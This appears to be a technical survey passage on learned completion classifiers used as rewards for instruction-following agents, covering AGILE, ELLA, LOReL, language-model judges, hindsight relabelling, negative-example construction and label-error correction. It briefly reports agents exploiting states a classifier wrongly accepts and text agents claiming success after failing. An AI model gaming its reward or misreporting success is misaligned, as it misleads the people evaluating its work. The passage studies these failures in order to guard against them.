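All three averages use the loss for a "not completed" label, −log(1 − D). The unlabelled states contain both successes and failures. The known positive examples show how much of the loss comes from the successes. Subtracting that amount leaves the loss from the failures, without anyone having to decide which individual states were successes.

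This works poorly with a large network unless there is a safeguard. The network can memorise the positive examples and push D so close to 1 on them that the subtracted term becomes very large. The estimated loss on failures then turns negative, which a real loss of this kind cannot be. Xu and Denil therefore use a version in which training stops lowering the estimate once it falls below a set limit.

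The tests used a simulated walking figure and a robot arm, with classifiers that received images but no instructions. In the lifting task, an ordinary GAIL classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as the policy improved, because it had learned to recognise particular recordings instead of success. The corrected classifier accepted both sets throughout. Both classifiers rejected almost all held-out failures. Agents trained with the corrected classifier came close to the expert at lifting an object. At stacking one block on another, they did much better than agents trained with ordinary GAIL but were still short of optimal.

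η is hard to set because it is unknown and changes during training. Xu and Denil found that the classifier treated everything as a failure when they set η too low and as a success when they set it too high. A value of 0.5 worked best, and they kept it fixed even though the true share of successes should rise as the agent improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same correction to a stored set of recordings, where the share does not change, and also fixes η at 0.5. Developers can avoid guessing η by having a validator label the negatives, but they then have to collect those labels.

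### Accuracy with and without the true reward

For the relations task, Bahdanau and colleagues also wrote a program that checked whether each instruction had been carried out, so they could train other agents on the true reward. AGILE learned more easily than an agent trained on that reward with the standard algorithm, A3C. The agent that reached 99.9% used A3C but was also trained to predict from recent states whether a reward was about to follow. All agents trained for 500 million steps, and each figure is an average of five runs.

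Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the classifier's early mistakes helped the learned reward outperform the true reward it imitates. During the first 20 million steps, false positives made up 20–50% of rewards, depending on ρ. An agent that got a block roughly into place could therefore earn some reward, and the classifier became stricter as it improved. Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance fit this explanation, but Bahdanau and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis, and the comparison does not separate the effect of false positives from other differences between the two rewards.

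False negatives stayed below 3% of rewards throughout. With ρ at 25%, the classifier's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. With higher values, both the classifier and the agent learned faster at first, but the agent's performance began to decline after 100–200 million steps. False positives also increased if ρ was too large, although one would expect successes mislabelled as failures to cause false negatives. Once the classifier starts rejecting real completions, the policy may drift towards wrong states that the classifier still accepts.

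The success rate also depended heavily on the number of positive examples. With 8,000 pairs, or about eight per instruction, the agent reached 60%. The best performance required 130,000 pairs, or about 130 per instruction. These are the highest success rates the agent showed at any point in training, and finding that point requires the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues also recommend tuning ρ separately for each task. A developer without a programmed reward would need labelled observations, in addition to the training examples, to find the best point in training and to tune ρ.

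A program also generated the positive examples, using a fixed definition of each relation, so they were perfectly consistent. People labelling the same pictures would sometimes disagree, and the experiment doesn't show how much disagreement the method can tolerate.

### New instructions and immovable blocks

Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether AGILE had memorised its instructions by keeping 10% of them out of both the positive examples and the agent's training tasks. The trained agent did as well on these instructions as on the others.

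This result concerns the policy. A trained agent acts without using the classifier, so its success on a new instruction does not show that the classifier would have been accurate on that instruction. The two networks have similar designs, so it is plausible that both generalised. Measuring the classifier's precision and recall on the held-out instructions would have shown whether it did.

The held-out instructions also closely resembled the training instructions. They recombined familiar shapes, colours and relations, and the standard networks already had a module for each term. Many held-out instructions also had an equivalent with the terms reversed, since placing a circle above a square is the same as placing the square below the circle. If the researchers chose the 10% at random, most of the held-out instructions would have had such an equivalent in the training set, so the agent would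 already have pursued the same goal states under a different description.

In a second experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues changed the environment instead of the instructions by making all red squares immovable after training. Almost every instruction was still possible to complete, but not always in the way the agent had learned. To put a red square beside a blue circle, for instance, it now had to bring the circle to the square. On instructions that mentioned a red square, its success rate fell from 98% to 52%.

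They then froze the classifier and continued training the policy in the altered world, using the classifier's outputs as the reward. Success rose to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the drop. This supports one of the main arguments for learning a reward separately from a policy. The meaning of "red square beside blue circle" had not changed, so the classifier was still useful after the agent's old behavior had stopped working.

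However, this was an easy test for the classifier, because the blocks looked the same as before and the completed arrangements were of kinds it had been trained on. When agents move to new surroundings, the classifier also receives unfamiliar observations, a harder test that later studies of unseen scenes address. The remaining 29-point gap to the original success rate could come from the classifier's errors, from a policy that had not fully unlearned its earlier behavior, or from the few tasks that had become impossible. Retraining a second policy on the true reward would help separate these causes.

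AGILE's success with formal expressions is also weak evidence that it would work with English. Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the modular networks with ones that read each expression as a sequence of symbols, without being given its structure, and the agent still succeeded in 97.5% of episodes. So the method does not depend on knowing the grammar in advance. But the sequences came from a small, regular language in which every term had one meaning, while an English speaker could ask for the same arrangement in dozens of ways.

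### A task without a programmed reward

The researchers were able to program the true reward for the relations task, so they could compare the learned reward with it. They deliberately didn't program a reward for their second task, arrangements, in which the agent had to form four blocks into one of nine patterns, including a square, a line, a circle and a "snake". The instruction gave the pattern and sometimes the colour of the blocks to use.

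The positive examples came from a program that drew each pattern in random positions, orientations and colours. It produced 100,000 pictures, about one for every 3,900 correct arrangements. The program simulated examples that people would find or label in a real application. It is less demanding to write than a reward function because it only has to produce some correct arrangements, not recognise all of them.

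Half of the episodes began with four blocks of one colour. The other half began with eight blocks, four in each of two colours, and the instruction specified which colour to arrange. Bahdanau and colleagues trained ten classifier-policy pairs and selected the one whose policy earned the most reward from its own classifier. They then inspected the final states of 200 episodes and judged 58% correct overall, including 92% of those with four blocks and 24% of those with eight.

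According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the agent usually started on the right pattern in the eight-block episodes, but the other blocks got in its way and it could not recover. That would mean the policy caused most of the failures. The 24% does not directly measure the classifier's accuracy, because people judged where the agent ended up, not whether the classifier was right along the way.

Selecting a pair by its own rewards is also risky. A policy can earn many rewards either by completing instructions or by finding states that its classifier wrongly accepts, and the selection rule cannot distinguish the two. The 92% in the four-block episodes shows that the selected policy was mostly completing instructions there. The developers needed human inspection to learn this, and to learn that performance was much worse in the other half of the task.

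### Rewarding progress on longer instructions

The relations task fits into 30 steps. If an instruction takes much longer, an untrained agent may never complete it, and then even a perfect classifier gives it nothing to learn from. *ELLA* (Mirchandani et al., 2021) uses a completion classifier to reward progress along the way. In its experiments in BabyAI, the grid world of rooms and doors, the classifier supplements the programmed reward rather than replacing it, because BabyAI's program still supplies the reward for completing the whole instruction.

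ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction) distinguishes high-level instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the green key", from low-level ones, such as "go to the red ball". It uses two classifiers:

- The termination classifier judges whether the agent has completed a low-level instruction. It is a completion classifier in the usual sense, trained in advance on labelled examples from the grid world.
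- The relevance classifier takes two instructions and predicts whether completing the low-level one helps with the high-level one. It learns while the agent trains.

To train the relevance classifier, the software records which low-level instructions the agent completed in each episode that fulfilled the high-level instruction. A single successful episode includes irrelevant steps, such as a detour past a blue box, but comparing several successes at the same instruction helps to remove them. The agent receives a small bonus, λ, when the termination classifier detects that it has completed a low-level instruction that the relevance classifier labels as relevant.

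Bonuses can distract an agent from its main task, and ELLA has two safeguards against this. The first subtracts the bonuses from the final reward of a successful episode. A bonus of λ at step t of an episode that ends at step N reduces the final reward by λγ^(t − N). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 at step 10 reduces a final reward at step 30 by about 0.31. After discounting, the two amounts cancel exactly, so a successful episode has the same return with or without bonuses. An unsuccessful episode keeps its bonuses, so an agent that has never completed the whole instruction can still learn from them.

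The second safeguard is to keep λ small enough that failure never pays better than success by an optimal policy. If there are K low-level instructions and each can earn one bonus, an unsuccessful episode collects at most λK. The slowest possible success, at the time limit H, is worth γ^H r, where r is the reward for finishing at that step. It is therefore sufficient that

λ < γ^H r / K.

In one task with a limit of 128 steps and 36 low-level instructions, this gives a λ of about 0.015, which was so small that it barely sped up learning. If an optimal policy needs fewer than 40 steps, the same reasoning allows a λ of 0.25, which worked well. Values of 3 and above, chosen to break the rule, distracted the agent and made learning unstable.

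These safeguards also limit the harm from classifier errors. A false positive from the termination classifier gives the agent an unwarranted bonus, but ELLA subtracts it if the episode succeeds. If the episode fails, all the bonuses together are still worth less than the reward for completing the instruction. A classifier that supplies the entire reward lacks this protection, which ELLA can provide only because a program reliably determines whether the agent completed the high-level instruction.

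The termination classifier needed a lot of data for such simple judgements. Mirchandani and colleagues used 15,000 positive and negative pairs for each low-level task. They acknowledge that the approach is less practical where such examples are expensive to collect.

The experiments compared ELLA with an agent that received no bonuses and with LEARN, an earlier method that rewards an agent when its recent actions seem relevant to the instruction. Each method had three runs on each of six tasks, and ELLA learned faster in four of them. In one task that required unlocking a door, an agent exploring at random seldom found the right key. ELLA gave the agent a bonus for picking up keys, and it soon discovered that a key of the right colour opened the door.

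In the fifth task, many high-level instructions were hardly more difficult than the low-level ones. For example, an agent that can go to a blue box needs only one more action to pick it up. The bonuses made no difference in this task.

The sixth task combined two actions in a specified order and had more than 1.5 million possible instructions, compared with 300 to 1,500 in the others. ELLA's advantage on it was marginal. The agent seldom received the same instruction twice, so ELLA could not compare successes to find out which steps mattered, and the relevance classifier was less accurate. Natural language makes this problem worse, because people rarely repeat a long request word for word. BabyAI's instructions also tend to name the objects involved, so a step like "go to the red ball" shares words with the instruction it helps complete, while a request to make breakfast doesn't hint that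 the agent should open the fridge.

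## Who labels the pairs, and where do the negative examples come from?

Programs can check completion at almost no cost per verdict, but they cover only the cases their programmers anticipated and tend to miss completions that take an unexpected form. People can judge whether almost any instruction was completed, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. Language models can do the same when the observation is text, and they cost less than people, but their typical errors vary with the model and the prompt.

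Validators often supply only positive examples. Developers then construct the negatives by recombining observations and instructions, usually without anyone checking the results. If the negatives are poorly chosen, a classifier can score well without properly using the instruction.

### Programs that compare text

The simplest validator is a program that compares two strings. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one to train language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Software first took random valid actions in each environment and recorded the observations. The researchers removed error messages, replayed the actions three times, and kept as targets only the observations that appeared every time. The agent started from the same initial configuration and earned a reward of 1 when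 its current observation matched the target exactly, after normalisation to remove superficial differences. This produced 8,000 tasks in ScienceWorld and 4,256 in ALFWorld without human labels.

The program always correctly determines whether two strings match, but an instruction rarely corresponds to a single string. One ALFWorld target is "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." If matching this string were the test for "heat a potato", an agent that heated potato 2 would fail. An agent that heated potato 1 would also fail if it were checked one step later, when the observation describes something else. Another target lists everything on a countertop, including three loaves of bread, two knives and a houseplant. If the instruction was to put bread there, a missing knife would make the match fail.

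Exact matching can also produce false positives when the text omits something relevant. The message about the potato is the same whether the fridge is open or closed, so it cannot be used to verify "heat a potato and close the fridge". Lei and colleagues therefore limit the method to environments where states are reproducible and observations reliably indicate the facts that matter for the task.

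An agent can learn useful skills even from this narrow test. After training on target strings alone, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 33.5% to 44.9% on ordinary ALFWorld tasks, though it fell from 23.6% to 21.0% on ScienceWorld. After further training on ordinary tasks, the model reached 92.0% on ALFWorld and 55.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 86.1% and 49.6% without the first stage. The first stage also gave the model more training overall, which could explain part of the gain. But in a separate comparison with equal amounts of preliminary training, a model first trained on ScienceWorld target strings reached 89.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 86.9% for one first trained on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks.

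The main limitation for training a completion classifier is that someone still has to connect target strings, such as "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1", with the instructions a user might write.

### People who describe recorded behaviour

One way to make that connection is to show people a recording and ask what happened in it. Nair and colleagues did this for the robot-arm classifier in their LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning) system. They took 3,000 recorded 50-step episodes of a robot at a desk with drawers, a cabinet and small objects. The recordings came from another project's agent while it was still learning, so many showed clumsy or pointless movement.

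Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the videos and described each one as a command. They chose their own wording, but could only write commands that the robot had completed. If the robot reached for a marker but failed to pick it up, the right description was "reach to the marker". They wrote two descriptions per episode, or 6,000 in total, with 1,699 distinct instructions.

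Almost half of the episodes were unusable because workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. Nair and colleagues removed these and kept 1,600. Without this cleaning, the robot's average success rate fell from 66% to 26%. The "do nothing" labels were particularly unreliable because workers had often written them when they were unsure.

A description directly provides one positive example, made up of the episode's first image, its last image and the instruction. To get more, Nair and colleagues paired any image from the first quarter of the episode with any image from the last quarter, which gives roughly 150 positives per description. Some are wrong, for example when the robot finished opening the drawer only in the last few steps, but the extra examples helped more than the errors hurt. With only the first and last images, average success was 32%.

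The negatives required no further human work. For half of them, the software paired an instruction with images from an episode that had a different instruction. For the other half, it kept the instruction and swapped the first and last images, so that a drawer being opened became a drawer being closed.

Nair and colleagues used the classifier to plan rather than to train a policy. At each planning stage, the software sampled many action sequences, used a second network to predict the camera images each would produce, and scored those images with the classifier. It then sampled new sequences similar to the highest-scoring ones, and after three rounds the robot carried out the best one. In ten trials per task, the robot succeeded 90% of the time at opening the left drawer, 40% at opening the right drawer, 50% at moving a stapler, 70% at reaching a marker and 80% at reaching the cabinet.

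They tested reworded instructions mainly in simulation, where a program had labelled 50,000 episodes of random movement with scripted phrases such as "turn faucet left". The test covered six tasks. For the last row of the table, nine volunteers rephrased the commands creatively, for example as "Spin nozzle left". The right-hand column gives results for the same design without the pretrained language encoder.

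| Instruction | Success with pretrained encoder | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' wording | 46% | 21% |

The encoder had already learned from ordinary text that "spin" and "turn" are related, so the classifier could handle words that never appeared in its labelled pairs. The real robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with a longer command for the left drawer, compared with 9 of 10 with the shorter one. For the stapler, it succeeded in 5 of 10 with either command.

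These are new descriptions of familiar tasks, and the figures measure the whole system rather than the classifier. Planning can also tolerate some scoring errors, because it depends only on which predicted outcome scores highest. If an unfamiliar wording lowered every score by the same amount, the robot would still choose the same actions, but a reward that is given only above a fixed threshold might never be given.

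### Language models as validators

A language model can label text observations without any examples from the environment. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works in MiniHack, a set of small levels based on the game NetHack. The agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door. Each of seven models received text maps of the level from before and after a single action, and had to decide whether the action had achieved either subgoal.

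The researchers compared the models' answers with a human annotator's on 256 such transitions, of which 171 achieved a subgoal. They ran the test once with the full game screen, 21 rows by 79 columns, and once with a 9-by-9 view around the agent. The table gives the full-screen result first, then the narrow-view result. The last column is Youden's index J, recall minus the false-positive rate, calculated from the study's counts.

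| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Command R | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 0.24 / 0.37 |
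| Mistral-7B | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.27 |

Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that most of the models are generally effective at recognising completion, and that the narrower view helps because the relevant facts are easier to find in a shorter input. They rank the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which the narrower view raised for five of the seven. But two-thirds of the transitions were completions, so a program that always answered "achieved" would have an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 0.80, higher than any model's F1 in this test. Such a program would have a J of zero. Measured by J, the narrower view helped four models and hurt three.

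The high precision figures also depend on this large share of completions. If only 1 transition in 500 were a completion, Llama-3-70B's precision with the full screen would fall from 97% to about 3%.

In another test, the models chose the subgoals themselves. With the full screen, Llama-3-70B found 165 of the 171 completions but also accepted 66 of the 85 other transitions. Some of those 66 may have fulfilled a reasonable subgoal that the annotator did not have in mind.

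The models in this study are now old, but newer work still finds weaknesses in prompted judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines text-based agents that claim success when the state of the environment shows that they failed. The judges appeared to rely on superficial signs, such as a confident closing message, rather than on evidence that anything had changed. With the same number of cases reviewed by people, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

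Training on the task also helped in Minecraft, where *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) tested completion detection from images on 4,674 examples, half of them completions. The trained detector reached 86.3% accuracy, with precision and recall both around 86%, and outperformed general-purpose models given the same images and instruction. Accuracy also depends on what the judge is asked to detect. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, large prompted judges reliably detected when a web agent was repeating itself (F1 of 84–90%) but were much less reliable at identifying unintended side effects (27–34%).

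### Relabelling in hindsight

An agent that fails at its instruction may still have achieved something else. Hindsight relabelling pairs the episode with an instruction that the agent did fulfil, turning the failure into a positive example. Nair and colleagues' workers did this by hand when they described the robot's movements. Hindsight Supervised Learning, the method in *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model with 70 billion parameters to do the relabelling.

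In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent in ALFWorld had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It put a mug in the fridge instead, so the relabelling model recorded the instruction "put a mug in a fridge". The model reads the whole episode, whether or not the agent succeeded, tracks where the agent is and what it carries, and lists every goal achieved along the way. Its prompt describes six types of valid goal. Li and colleagues then train a much smaller agent, with 1 billion parameters, to imitate the actions that led to each goal, leaving out those the relabelling model marks as irrelevant. They use the relabelled episodes as demonstrations, but the same episodes could supply positive pairs for a completion classifier.

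The method assumes that recognising an achieved goal is easier than achieving it, since a validator can read the results of actions that the agent had to predict. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled episodes by hand and found 180 correct. When the same large model acted as the agent in ALFWorld, it succeeded in only 34% of tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in unfamiliar ones.

These percentages support the assumption but measure different things. The relabelling model could output whatever easy goals the agent had happened to achieve, whereas the acting model had to complete the assigned one. The gap may also be smaller for newer models. Lei and colleagues report that four prompted models, including GPT-5.2, succeeded in 77–86% of ALFWorld tasks.

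Adding relabelled episodes to the expert demonstrations raised the small agent's average success rate over three training runs from 79.5% to 93.6% in familiar rooms and from 75.9% to 96.3% in unfamiliar ones. Gains were smaller in an online-shopping simulation, where an episode can achieve only one goal. Relabelling only the final goal of failed episodes, as earlier methods did, worked much worse. In the unfamiliar rooms, one such agent succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% when the model relabelled every goal.

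Relabelling, which produces the extra labels, took 62 of the roughly 98 seconds in an average training step, more than collecting the episodes and updating the agent combined. In a Minecraft crafting simulation, the researchers saved part of this time because the text named the crafted item, so a program could read the name directly.

Relabelling also favours goals that are easy to achieve by accident. With 800 expert demonstrations, about twice as many relabelled episodes involved putting one object somewhere as putting two there, and less than 5% involved examining an object under a lamp. The agent succeeded least often on the lamp tasks, about 55% of the time. A classifier trained on such data would have few positive examples for the instructions that agents fail most often.

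### Building negatives from a text episode

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "put the mug in the fridge" and these four observations:

1. "You see a mug on the table. You see a closed fridge."
2. "You carry a mug. You see a closed fridge."
3. "You carry a mug. You see an open fridge."
4. "You see an open fridge. You see a mug in the fridge."

The fourth observation and the instruction make a positive pair. Developers can build negatives in several ways, each of which allows a different shortcut if used alone.

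| Source of the negative | Example | Shortcut | When the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier observation | Observation 2 with the original instruction | Accept anything that looks like the end of an episode | The agent had already finished |
| Another episode's instruction | Observation 4 with "water the plant" | Check whether the instruction's nouns appear in the text | The observation happens to fulfil both instructions |
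| Near-miss instruction | Observation 4 with "put the plate in the fridge" | Reject wordings that occur only in negatives | The changed instruction is also fulfilled |
| Failed attempt | A run that ends with the mug beside the fridge | Recognise the style of an agent that usually fails | The attempt actually succeeded |

Earlier observations include some very informative negatives, such as observation 3, which is one action short of success. But if all negatives came from earlier in the same episode, the classifier could ignore the instruction and learn that a mug in a fridge means "completed". It would then accept observation 4 for "close the fridge". AGILE took its negatives from the agent's own attempts, so once the agent had learned its tasks, many of these negatives were real completions.

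Negatives with instructions from other episodes force the classifier to use the instruction, though matching a few words may be enough. "Water the plant" shares no noun with observation 4, so the classifier can reject that pair without learning the difference between carrying a mug near a fridge and putting it inside. Still, removing these negatives in Nair and colleagues' simulation cut success from 56% to 27%.

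Some random negatives are mislabelled because people describe the same action in different words. Workers describing the 1,600 robot episodes wrote "open the left drawer" 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times, and the software treated these as different instructions. If every episode kept both its descriptions, about 3% of the random negatives for "open the left drawer" were recordings described as "open left drawer".

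Swapping the start and end of an episode creates a negative example with the same objects, so the classifier can't succeed by matching nouns. In a text environment, the classifier would receive observation 4 as "before" and observation 1 as "after". On the real robot, removing the swapped negatives lowered average success from 66% to 36%. The two reaching tasks were unaffected, but success fell to zero for the right drawer and the stapler, and from 90% to 30% for the left drawer. In the simulation, which had far more data and a fixed scene, removing them made almost no difference.

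The robot did better on the stapler instruction with the swapped negatives, which is odd because most of them were mislabeled. A reversed recording of a stapler being moved still shows a stapler that has moved. Ten trials per task are too few to explain the improvement.

A near-miss instruction tests whether the classifier interprets a particular word correctly. If the original instruction is "put the mug in the fridge", changing "mug" to "plate" tests little when no plate is visible, because noun matching still gives the right answer. "Take the mug out of the fridge" is harder because both objects appear in the observation. Random substitutions can also produce instructions like "put the fridge in the mug", which the classifier can reject without using the observation. Developers can reduce this problem by using the same near-miss instructions in positive pairs from other episodes. They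 also have to check for synonyms, since changing "mug" to "cup" may leave the instruction fulfilled.

Failed attempts most closely resemble what the classifier will have to judge in use, but they need a validator. If the successes come from expert demonstrations and the failures from a weak agent, the classifier may also learn to tell the two sources apart by recognising wandering, instead of judging whether the task was completed. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes making closely matched failures in a simulated support desk by having a script complete each task correctly and a program then introduce a single fault. The labels are exact, but a classifier trained on these failures might learn to detect only the kinds of fault that the program produces.

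Combining several sources removes many of these shortcuts. To look for those that remain, a developer can train one classifier on the instructions alone and another on the observations alone. If either does much better than chance on balanced data, the labels can be partly predicted without comparing the two inputs. This check would miss noun matching, which uses both inputs, so the test set should also include pairs like observation 3 with the original instruction.

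### How validator errors limit the classifier

Random labelling errors distort the classifier's output in the same way that random wrong verdicts distort the average reward. If the validator labels an uncompleted pair "completed" with probability a and a completed pair "not completed" with probability b, and t is the true probability of completion given the observation and instruction, a classifier with enough training data approaches

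D(o, i) = a + (1 − a − b)t.

If the validator rejects 10% of completions and accepts 10% of failures, the classifier outputs 0.9 for a clear completion and 0.1 for a clear failure. A threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly, so the classifier can be more accurate than its validator. Random errors mainly increase the amount of data it needs.

More data from the same validator only reinforces a systematic error. In one of Li and colleagues' 20 wrong relabels, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge but never put it inside, and the model recorded "put a cool tomato in fridge". If a validator makes this mistake every time, a is 1 for such pairs and the classifier learns that cooling a tomato is enough. A test set labelled by that validator won't reveal the error, because the classifier will agree with the labels.

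Double labelling provides an estimate of random errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, two to four graduate students independently judged each recording, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. If each student had the same error rate e and their mistakes were independent, the disagreement rate would be

2e(1 − e) = 11.6%,

which gives an e of about 6%. A perfect classifier tested against one such student's labels would appear to be only 94% accurate. The students discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label, which should have removed many of these errors. But agreement cannot expose a mistake that everyone makes, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

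Comparing two people's labels is also informative only if they labeled independently. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests how well language models judge progress on computer tasks, compares each annotator's labels with those a reviewer made before seeing the annotator's work. If the reviewer had only approved or corrected existing labels, agreement would probably have been higher even if the labels were no better.

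An audit checks a sample of labels more carefully than the validator did. Of the 200 relabels that Li and colleagues sampled, 180 were correct, which implies an accuracy of roughly 85–93% after allowing for sampling error. This measures precision, since they sampled only goals that the model had labeled as achieved. Finding achieved goals that the model missed would require reading whole episodes.

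Recall can also mislead if the audit contains only one kind of case. In *trajectory-judge*, a 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the user's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34–76% of the runs containing certain faults. These faults did not change the reply, so the judge had the same input for the correct runs and flagged those just as often. When it received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones.

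If an audit provides both a and b, developers can estimate the true number of completions by applying the backward correction for rewards to the labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) identifies this method as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. If the validator labels a share m of pairs "completed", the true share is

(m − a) / (1 − a − b).

For example, if m is 12%, a is 5% and b is 20%, the true share is about 9.3%. The formula corrects the average but not the individual labels the classifier learns from.

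Estimating b is difficult when completions are rare. Suppose 1 pair in 500 is a completion and an auditor checks 200 random pairs labelled "not completed" without finding a mistake. The true share of missed completions among those labels could still be as high as 1.5%, several times the 0.2% of all pairs that are completions, so the audit can't rule out a validator that misses nearly every completion. To measure b, the auditor needs a sample rich in likely completions, such as the final observations of expert demonstrations.

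## How are the pairs stored, balanced and updated?

Developers can train a completion classifier on the labelled pairs alone. But they also need to know which validator produced each verdict and where each observation came from if they want to correct verdicts later, test the classifier fairly or keep the data relevant as the agent changes.

### What one record contains

This is one full record from an imaginary household simulation:

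| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "You carry a mug. You see an open fridge." | Relabelling without running the simulation again |
| Instruction | "put the mug in the fridge" | Keeping whole instructions out of training |
| Verdict | Not completed | Training and balancing |
| Validator and version | Language model A, prompt 3 | Finding every verdict from a faulty validator |
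| Environment and seed | Kitchen 12, seed 4071 | Holding out whole environments and replaying episodes |
| Episode and step | Episode 883, step 17 | Finding earlier observations and near-copies |
| Policy | Copy saved after 2 million steps | Checking whether the data resemble what the agent does now |

The seed is the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. With the seed and a log of the agent's actions, developers can usually recreate the episode exactly.

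If each record includes the validator's version, developers can correct a faulty prompt and relabel only the pairs the validator judged with it. For example, prompt 3 might make the validator treat any cooled tomato as a tomato in the fridge. Keeping the old verdict beside the new one is better than overwriting it, because comparing the two shows how often the old validator was wrong.

Relabelling from the stored text works only if the text is correct. If the fault is in the state that the validator checked, developers need to replay the episode. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while testing agents on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers and a program checks the final state of a database. The program replaced the agent's database with the reference solution's and never restored it. Chen's software scored each episode afterwards, so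 it usually compared the reference solution with itself. (The benchmark's own software reads the result earlier and was unaffected.)

In the records, 4,194 of 4,320 episodes had a correct database. When Chen replayed the stored actions on a clean database, only 2,883 did, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

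The verdict field also needs a third value, "not judged". *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes software that graded an episode only if it ended in certain ways and stored all others as failures. The paper reports that fixing this raised one agent's accuracy from 30% to 43%. In a classifier's training data, the same mistake would turn unjudged completions into negative examples.

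When a run is stopped early, even complete records cannot show what would have happened next. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) re-scored 115,200 saved runs on question-answering tasks under more lenient rules without running the models again. But some of its set-ups stop a run at the first invalid action, and re-scoring cannot recover what the agent would have done afterwards. The same applies when a classifier wrongly outputs "completed" and ends an episode. Correcting the verdict turns that observation into a useful negative example but does not recover the rest of the episode.

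### Duplicates and rare completions

An agent that stands still for 50 steps produces 50 identical observations. The validator needs to judge that text only once per instruction, so removing duplicates before labelling saves money. Removing them from the training data is riskier, because it changes how much each observation counts towards the loss. Storing one copy of each pair with a count of how often it occurred lets developers choose later whether to weight by frequency.

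Completions are usually rare, and a classifier trained on the raw data may learn little from them. Developers can collect more, for example by hindsight relabelling, or make the existing ones count for more by sampling them more often or increasing their weight in the loss. As with Nair and colleagues' balanced batches, such reweighting inflates the classifier's outputs, but this is easy to correct. If completions make up a share k of the training data and a share m of the observations in use, then

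real odds = output odds × [m / (1 − m)] / [k / (1 − k)].

When k is one half and m is 1 in 500, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a real probability of about 17%. The formula assumes that both the completions and the failures in training resemble those in use.

Balancing the whole dataset is not enough, because individual instructions can remain unbalanced. Suppose "pick up the mug" is completed in 90% of its pairs and "wash the plate" in 10%. If both have the same number of pairs, the dataset is balanced overall, yet a classifier can reach 90% accuracy by ignoring the observation and always accepting the first instruction and rejecting the second.

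*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a weighting that avoids this, for a reward model that scores solutions to maths problems. If a share μ of the solutions to a problem are correct, each correct solution gets a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one a weight of μ, so both groups have the same total weight, μ(1 − μ). Applied to instructions, this would give each completion of "pick up the mug" a weight of 0.1 and each failure 0.9 if 90% of the attempts were completions. An instruction that the agent has never completed would get no weight, so developers would have to find some completions of it first.

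### Splitting by instruction and environment

Developers set aside part of the data as a test set to measure how well the classifier judges new cases. If they assign pairs at random, which is the simplest method, a classifier can do well by remembering episodes, because consecutive observations in an episode often differ by only a few words. When 80% of pairs are randomly assigned to training, a test observation from the middle of an episode has a 96% chance of having at least one of its neighboring steps in the training set.

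*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of photographs of data-centre hardware, measures this problem as a leakage rate, the share of test items with a near-copy in the training set. The rate was 0.75 for a random split and necessarily zero when the researchers kept each group of near-copies on the same side of the split. They found near-copies by comparing compact fingerprints of the images. For text observations, developers could remove details such as step counts and then compare the remaining words.

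Leakage can account for much of a classifier's apparent accuracy. In *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026), a classifier's F1, averaged over classes, fell from 0.885 on a random split to 0.653 on a split that kept each series of images entirely in the training set or the test set. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, found a similar effect in records of AI agents. Information about which steps relied on earlier ones seemed to help predict whether a coding agent would fail, raising ROC-AUC by 0.085. When Zhao kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, the same information lowered ROC-AUC by 0.011.

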